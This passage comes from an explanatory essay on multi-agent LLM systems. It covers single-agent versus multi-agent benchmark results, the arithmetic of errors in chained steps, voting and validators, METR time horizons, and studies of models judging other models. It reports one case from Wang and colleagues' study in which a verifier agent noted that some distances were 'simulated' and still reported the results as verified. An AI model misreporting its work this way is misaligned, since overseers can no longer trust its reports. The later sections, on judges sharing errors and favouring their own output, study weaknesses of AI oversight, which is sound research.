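The changes are relative. On financial analysis, the centralised design raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

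The Minecraft tasks involve crafting an item from a recipe, and each move changes which moves are possible next. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The multi-agent system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up capacity they needed for planning.

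Averaged over all tasks and designs, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%, so the average is almost useless as a guide to any particular task.

### How firm is the 45% rule?

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

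0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when B is 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) after a correction for the small number of task sets (six).

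Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that survives their corrections shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better. That would be true whether or not adding agents helped.

The table gives some weaker support for this. All four designs did worse than a single agent on software repair, where the single agent already succeeded more than half the time. But the best design did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and hardly any better on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent already does.

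The team later ran three newer models on the web research tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in the best multi-agent design. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The models that scored lower alone gained more, as the rule predicts. But the regression predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, and it was not the best for any of them.

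The budgets may not have been equal either. The single agent and the centralised design had nearly the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the paper reports about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent. The centralised system must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. The budget matching presumably covered only reasoning tokens and left out messages and repeated prompts, which a company also has to pay for.

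### Why 17.2 and 1.2 can both be right

Kim and colleagues report that the independent design amplifies errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for the centralised one. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents give 17.2 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. A single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, so a system that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

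For failed tasks, the paper has a separate measure:

task-level amplification = multi-agent failure rate ÷ single-agent failure rate

The independent design fails 63.0% of the time, and 63.0 ÷ 53.4 is about 1.2. The paper's range for this measure is roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. A trace is the record of everything the agents wrote and did during a task, and the team analysed its tokens to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. An agent might follow a wrong lead for many steps without changing the outcome, because the system would have failed anyway or because it later recovered. Those extra steps would increase the trace-level figure but not the number of failed tasks.

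Somewhat oddly, the highest figure is for agents that never exchange messages and, by the paper's count, have no coordination failures. The trace-level measure also had no significant effect on success in the regression once the other factors were included. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is a reason to expect more wasted work when nothing compares the agents' outputs, but it is not a reason to expect four times as many wrong answers.

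### The case for a single agent

The case against splitting work is that every hand-off loses context and that better models make many hand-offs unnecessary. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, illustrates the loss of context with a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The agent building the background misinterprets its task and produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the agent building the bird makes one that moves incorrectly. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

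Showing both agents the original request would help, but they could still choose different visual styles. Yan explained that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a bird has also chosen a style, and the other agent can't follow that choice without seeing the drawing. Yan recommended a single agent with one continuous history as the default.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the argument a mathematical form. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message written from C. Then

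I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. A reader with the full material could always write the same message and then use only that, so its best possible error rate is at least as low.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models can overlook a detail in a long document or be distracted by irrelevant text. If these problems are bad enough, a good summary may be more useful to a model than the original. Tran and Kiela accept this and expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when the context is long or noisy.

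Better models have also made some hand-offs unnecessary. In 2024, many models were bad at editing code in the required format, so builders had a large model describe each change in words and a small one rewrite the file. The small model often misinterpreted instructions that were slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, according to Yan, a single model more often decided on the change and edited the file itself.

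### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their argument with four models on questions that require facts from several sources, and they limited the total number of thinking tokens. A single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best multi-agent design averaged 38.0%.

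Some models were exceptions. On one set of questions with a 500-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in a debate. This gain may come from extra computation, because Tran and Kiela found that Google's interface didn't reliably enforce thinking budgets and that systems making several calls produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit.

Another fair comparison is to ask one model the same question several times and take a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents reached 71.5%, and a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, reached 74.7%. The debate used more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

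Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for how many single answers would cost as much as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, when each agent reads the others' latest messages, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, r is 0.5 and the debate costs as much as 20 single answers. In the review as a whole, 123 comparisons favoured several agents over a single answer, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling.

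The same paper explains how a debate can make an accurate group less accurate. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%, because it has more right answers to lose. In a real debate, these chances would depend on how many of the other agents agree, but this is a plausible reason discussion helps weak models more than strong ones.

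*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for automatically designing a multi-agent system for a task. The resulting systems usually did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, and cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which the systems improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the automatically designed roles were redundant, and some of the systems amounted to little more than a vote.

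### Customer service and other newer tests

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a test closer to the lamp shop. In about 7,950 conversations, an AI system handled requests about flights, shop orders or phone problems, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. The test compared a single agent with tools to a system made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy.

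The team of agents scored 28 percentage points lower on average than the single agent (95% interval 12 to 44). It did worse in 12 of the 13 main combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that a team should help when the single agent scores below 45%. The single agent scored clearly below that in two of the combinations, but the team still did worse, by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though reducing them is one of the main reasons to divide the roles.

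A design flaw may explain much of this loss. The orchestrator had no access to the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only about a quarter of its instructions to make a change were carried out exactly as written, and some named tools that didn't exist. In a small trial, giving it the definitions raised that share to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. Also, none of the models was among the strongest of late 2026. The result is strong evidence against the system they built, but weaker evidence against multi-agent customer service in general.

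Other recent tests have found large gains. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) compared single attempts by three models from the GPT-5.4 family with workflows built from those models. On a navigation puzzle, the best single model scored 0.10 and the workflows averaged 0.89. On a Sudoku puzzle, where the single model already scored 0.98, the workflows averaged 0.95. On seven puzzles that none of the three models could solve, the workflows scored 0.05 or less. This suggests that workflows help most with tasks that are within a model's reach but too hard for one attempt. The comparison doesn't show whether more attempts by one model would have done as well.

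In *ST-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 alone scored 11.0 out of 100 and the best multi-agent system scored 32.0. The gain came mainly from finishing more of the analyses. Among analyses that produced realistic numbers, the best multi-agent systems met about the same share of accuracy targets as the single agent. Finishing more analyses helps users who would otherwise get nothing, but a company that already gets an answer every time shouldn't expect to triple its accuracy.

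### Cognition's later position

In April 2026, ten months after advising against multi-agent systems, Yan reported that some were working at Cognition. These mostly left changes to the code to a single agent, while others reviewed it or gave advice. Cognition had also begun to let one Devin divide a large project among several others. This took more work than expected because the managing agent tended to act as if the others had the same information it did. Yan still regarded free-form networks of agents as "mostly a distraction".

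The code reviewer worked best when it started without the writing agent's history. This seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share as much context as possible, but the reviewer still reads the changed code and can look up anything else it needs. It lacks only the long record of how the writing agent produced the code, which may contain the reasoning that led to the mistake. The checking model in the lamp shop also started without the earlier history, but it couldn't see the photo.

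The writing agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to judge which of the reviewer's complaints matter. Without this step, the two agents can keep repeating the same exchange or change things the user asked for. Yan's evidence comes from a company that sells these agents, but the inclusion of a design that fell short makes it more credible.

### What a single agent still needs

The "single agent" in these experiments is usually a chain in the sense used here, so when it wins a comparison, one kind of chain has beaten another. In Kim and colleagues' office tasks, the agent had 16 tools, and in Yang and Shi's study, it could search and change an airline's records. Even the majority vote needs code to collect and count the answers.

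The results count mainly against designs in which several models discuss the same information or pass a job along under different titles. They count much less against tools and checks that bring in outside evidence, because Tran and Kiela's proof covers messages written from material that the single agent already has. An order record or a failed software test gives the model new information that it could not get by thinking longer.

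Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a system by hand for invented problems about investors' profits. One model turned each problem into a fixed structure, others found the relevant prices and did the calculations, and ordinary code ran the steps and picked the winning investor. This system beat the automatically designed ones and, except with the older GPT-4o, offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than voting. These problems really did have separate parts, since one investor's profit doesn't depend on another's, and code handled the coordination.

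In the lamp shop, one model could read the message, the photo and the refund policy and fill in the form, which would remove the hand-off where the photo disappeared. But the shop would still need the order lookup, the format check and the payment rule, and it would no longer have a second model that might catch the first one's mistakes in reading the photo.

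## The arithmetic of errors in a chain

The lamp shop's loss from dropping its second model would depend on how often the first one misreads a photo and how many of those misreadings the second would catch. With those two rates, a little algebra gives the error rate of the whole chain. The rates have to come from elsewhere, and most of the ones below are invented. The calculation also needs assumptions about how errors relate to each other, which can change the answer as much as the rates do.

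### Steps in series

Suppose that a chain has n steps, that all of them must be right, and that each is right with probability p whatever happens at the others. The first two are both right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

P(chain right) = pⁿ

If each step in a 20-step chain is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). At 99% per step, it is right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ = 0.82). For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

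In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a task can get before its success rate falls to some level s. The limit is ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. At 99% per step, the success rate for the whole task falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

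### Adding a validator

Suppose a step is correct 90% of the time, and a validator passes 95% of correct outputs and catches 80% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct, and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are wrong, and 20 of those pass. So 87.5% of all outputs pass, and 2.3% of the ones that pass are wrong (20 out of 875).

Over five such steps, a case that clears every check is right 89% of the time, since (855/875)⁵ = 0.89. Without checks, 59% of cases are right (0.9⁵). But only 51% of cases clear all five checks without a retry or escalation (0.875⁵).

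In a batch of 1,000 cases, the chain without checks finishes all of them and gets 410 wrong, while the chain with checks finishes 513 and gets 56 wrong. The checks greatly reduce the number of wrong results, but the shop has to handle the 487 unfinished cases, about 134 of which had been right at every step.

The simplest response to a rejected step is to run it again. If each attempt is independent, a step needs 1.14 attempts on average, and nearly every case eventually clears with the same 89% accuracy. Retrying works much less well if the model makes the same mistake every time. If the validator's verdict also varies between attempts, a wrong output has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 20% on a single attempt (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). Builders should therefore limit retries and send the remaining cases to a person.

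### When the validator shares the model's blind spots

The validator may be worst at the cases the first model gets wrong. Suppose half of the first model's errors come from blurred photos that the validator always misreads too, and the validator catches 80% of the rest. It then catches only 40% of all errors, and accuracy among cases that pass all five checks falls from 89% to 71%.

Meanwhile, the share of cases that pass all five checks rises from 51% to 64%, because the validator rejects fewer wrong outputs. A company that monitors only its pass rate would see this as an improvement.

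The builder could add a second validator, but it removes no further errors if it makes the same decisions as the first. If it is equally good but makes its mistakes independently, it catches 80% of the errors the first one missed and cuts false acceptances from 20 per 1,000 outputs to 4.

| Check after each step | Outputs that pass | Wrong among those | Cases that clear five steps | Right among those |
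|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 100% | 59% |
| Validator that catches 80% of errors | 87.5% | 2.3% | 51% | 89% |
| Validator that catches 40% of errors | 91.5% | 6.6% | 64% | 71% |
| Two validators that catch 80% each, with identical decisions | 87.5% | 2.3% | 51% | 89% |
| Two validators that catch 80% each, independently | 81.6% | 0.5% | 36% | 98% |

Each validator in the independent pair also rejects some correct outputs. Only 36% of cases now get through five steps without help.

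Real validators probably fall between these two extremes. With the blurred photos, adding a second validator that can't read them either would reduce false acceptances from 60 per 1,000 outputs to 52, and adding more of the same kind could never reduce them below 50. A simple check that uses different evidence, such as asking the customer for a sharper photo, could prevent more false acceptances than all of these validators together.

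Voting has the same limit. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. Some cases trigger a shared failure that changes every worker's error rate. Suppose this happens in 5% of cases, and each worker is wrong 90% of the time in those cases and 10% of the time otherwise. A single worker is then wrong 14% of the time. If the nine workers erred independently at that rate, the majority would be wrong 0.4% of the time, but with the shared failures it is wrong 5.1% of the time.

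The floor also exists when cases don't divide so neatly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes that a common factor influences every vote to some degree. For a simple majority in a very large committee, its result becomes

error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is one agent's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the committee is still wrong 3.5% of the time, even with a million members. With ρ at zero, its error rate would fall towards zero as it grew. Zero is a poor assumption for language models, since the errors of the three models in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

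### What pⁿ leaves out

Correlated errors are harmful between a model and its validator, but they can help between the steps of a chain. Take 20 steps that are each right 95% of the time. If all the errors fall on the same 5% of cases, perhaps because the customers in those cases write in a language the model handles badly, the chain is right 95% of the time. If every case instead has exactly one wrong step, the chain is never right. The 36% from the formula applies only if errors are independent. A builder who knows only the average accuracy of each step knows only that the chain's accuracy is between 0% and 95%.

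The formula also treats every error as fatal. If the intake model records the lamp's delivery date as Tuesday instead of Monday, the claim is still within 14 days and the refund is the same. In other cases, the model may make a serious mistake but notice and repair it. If a step goes wrong with probability e, a share h of errors does no harm, and the model repairs a share r of the rest in time, then the chance of a harmful error at each step is

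e × (1 − h) × (1 − r)

Repairing errors greatly raises the chance of completing a long task. If each of 500 steps has a 1% chance of error and no errors are repaired, the task succeeds 0.7% of the time. If the model repairs 90% of its errors, the task succeeds 61% of the time.

It is hard to measure how often agents repair their mistakes by studying only failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but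 kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

This shows how repair fails, but not how often, because runs in which an agent fully repaired its error would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The failed runs also contain some successful repairs. In 11 of them, human annotators had blamed an earlier step than the one Wang and colleagues identified as the origin of the failure. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the earlier error, and a different mistake caused the run to fail.

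The study also suggests that restoring a saved state is often not enough. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

### Errors that breed errors

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a supplied table, and added the number to a running total. The models answered without reasoning first. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

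The team then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long history, but a history full of errors still made them less accurate. This may be because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a text with many errors is likely to continue with more.

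Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and was right at least 80% of the time. If its error rate was constant, that works out to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions.

Long tasks with more freedom can still go wrong suddenly. In the Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. A constant error rate per step would not produce this pattern.

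### Half-lives for agents

Counting steps is difficult when an agent chooses its own, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. This is the series formula with minutes in place of steps:

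P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the model, the 80% success horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord suggested that these tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

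In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change over time. For every model, k was below 1, typically about 0.6, which would mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the actual figure is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier ones. The failure rate appears to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote,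 and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't rule it out, however much data they include.

For business chains, high success rates matter more, because few companies would accept a refund system that works half the time. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a constant failure rate, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. With a Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, it is about 37 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

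### Why agents can finish day-long tasks

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate, an agent would complete a 12-hour task about once in 4,700 attempts.

A constant failure rate is still compatible with this result if the rate is much lower than before, at about 5.6% per hour of human work. But if a 12-hour task takes an agent 500 actions, and every mistake is fatal, the agent can make a mistake in only about one action in 700. Agents make mistakes far more often than that, such as writing code that fails to run, but the task can still succeed because they read the error message and try again.

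The improvement probably comes from both fewer mistakes and better repair. Time horizons can't show how much comes from each, because METR's curve is based only on whether the agent completed each task. The horizons are also imprecise, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, because difficulty barely changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

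This casts little doubt on the direction of progress. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update included longer tasks and that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

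That difference matters for chains because repair depends on some sign of an error. A coding agent can run its program and see it crash. When the lamp shop's intake model writes "damaged: true" without good evidence, nothing crashes, and the next component has no reason to send the case back. A model that can complete 12 hours of programming may therefore still make errors that nobody repairs in a five-step refund chain.

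### A million steps without an error

Splitting a long task can keep the error rate of each step down. Zhao gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of calculations, each depending on the previous result. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When those steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573, mostly because the prompt contained longer lists of numbers. Starting a new task at step 25, with the correct value supplied, returned the error rate to about that of the short task.

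*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. At one error per 1,000 moves, a model working alone would have essentially no chance of finishing.

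Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and made a separate series of calls for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, and repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

If an answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

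1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes per move. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting after every move is essential. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and by the paper's formulas the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on the results of long calculations. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly attributes the result to combining tiny subtasks with a cross-check on each.

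The method worked under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Every move had one right answer, code could compare answers exactly, and the models were far more likely to give the right answer than any other. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle perfectly, but their aim was to test whether models could carry out a very long task.

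Errors also had to be nearly independent between calls. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. A formatting mistake was often a sign that the model had become confused, so a chain that forces every answer into a valid schema hides that sign.

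Few business decisions meet these conditions. The lamp shop could ask its intake model about the photo three or thirty times and fill in the damage field only when one answer had a clear lead. That would remove occasional errors. But if the model tends to treat a torn box as proof of a broken lamp, most of the votes will be "true", and extra votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

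## Tests of models that check other models

A validator model's usefulness depends mainly on the share of wrong outputs it catches, which a builder can't guess. Researchers measure this share by giving the validator outputs whose quality they already know from an answer key, from expert labels, or because they planted the errors themselves. The validator accepts or rejects each output. Its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs it rejects.

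The labels in such a test are fair only if they rest on evidence the judge also has. Someone who has read a finished paper may know that the method failed, while a judge that reads only the research proposal has to predict the failure. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,099 research proposals. Its labels come from reviewers, but experts also judged 327 of the proposals without other evidence.

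### High agreement with many missed errors

Reports on judging models often give a single figure, the share of cases on which the judge agrees with people. When errors are rare, a judge can score well on this measure and still miss most of them. For example, if experts examine 1,000 approved refund claims and find that 20 should have been refused, a judge that accepts every approval agrees with the experts on 98% of the claims but misses all 20 errors.

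| Validator | Wrong claims passed (of 20) | Right claims rejected (of 980) | Agreement with experts | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Lenient model | 10 | 10 | 98.0% | 50% |
| Strict model | 2 | 49 | 94.9% | 10% |

The strict model catches the most errors but has the lowest agreement, because it also rejects 49 good claims. Staff would have to look through 67 rejected claims to find the 18 bad ones, which is probably worthwhile only for large refunds.

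Statisticians often correct agreement for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated judges with the same pass rates would agree. When agreement is corrected for this, the validator that passes everything scores 0, the lenient model 0.49 and the strict model 0.40. The correction shows that the first validator is useless, but it still ranks the lenient model above the strict one because it treats a false rejection as equally bad as a false acceptance. A builder therefore needs to know the false rejection and false acceptance rates separately.

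Rare errors also make the false-acceptance rate hard to estimate precisely. If a judge passes 2 of 20 wrong claims, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 32%. If it passes 20 of 200, the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%, but with only 2% of claims wrong, the shop would have to label 10,000 claims to find 200 wrong ones. Planting errors takes much less labeling, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make.

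### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who compared agent designs.) The study used answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

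When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for how often two models should agree when both are wrong. Exam writers include tempting wrong answers, which people also choose, and where the answer key is mistaken, two models that seem to share an error may both be right. These effects can't explain all the agreement, though. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

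Using a validator from another company reduces shared errors only a little. With other factors held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

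The team then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

A judge passes more errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and the judge gets 150 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will be wrong on about 30 of those 200 questions and will pass the roughly 10 where it chooses the same wrong answer. If it is instead wrong on 100 of the 200 and chooses the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it passes 60.

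This design may underestimate the judge. A real validator reads an answer before ruling on it, and may spot a mistake in the reasoning that it would have made if it had answered the question itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to real use. Without an answer key, nine judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions.

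To measure how similar a judge and a model were, the team gave both a multiple-choice version of the same exam and used the formula above to correct their agreement for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The team's measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

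All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, partly because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and generally lower for the larger judges.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B acted as the judge and marked as correct 71% of the written answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If their written answers were right about as often, the judge must have passed at least half of the small model's wrong answers and about a third of the Llama model's. Written questions are usually harder because they offer no options, so the judge probably passed an even larger share of the wrong answers. Resemblance between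 the judge and the model it graded made the judging worse, but the judge also passed many wrong answers from a model outside its own family.

These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. The high error correlations in the more recent study of AI systems that settle prediction markets suggest that models still share errors. The results also don't establish cause, which would require making a judge less similar to a model without making the judge less capable.

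Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They regard this as a safety concern, since people may rely more on AI judges as models improve. The number of errors that get through a chain, though, depends on the first component's error rate as well as the share the validator misses. Suppose better models cut the first component's error rate from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors the validator misses rises from 30% to 60%. Undetected errors fall from 3% to 1.2% of outputs, but the validator now catches errors in 0.8% of outputs instead of 7%, and may no longer be worth its running cost and false rejections.

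### Preference for a model's own output

Goel and colleagues cite studies from 2024 which found that judges favour their own output. Many leaderboards therefore exclude the judge from the ranking. This keeps a judge from raising its own rank, but models that make mistakes similar to the judge's still have an advantage.

If an employee corrects a model's draft and the same model then chooses which version to send, self-preference may lead it to choose its own draft. Hiding who wrote each version may not help, because whatever led the model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to rate that answer highly. Results from 2024 may not hold for a current model, so a builder should test the model on pairs where experts clearly preferred a human's version to the model's own, and count how often it picks its own.

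### Judgements without an answer key

Many business decisions depend on judging whether a plan is sensible or a report is good enough, rather than on finding a right answer as in an exam. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

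The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that researcher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would manage 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests at the time, did about as well as guessing.

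No model came close to the 77%, although Baig and colleagues think future models could. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the test is much better for showing that models are weak at this task than for ranking them.

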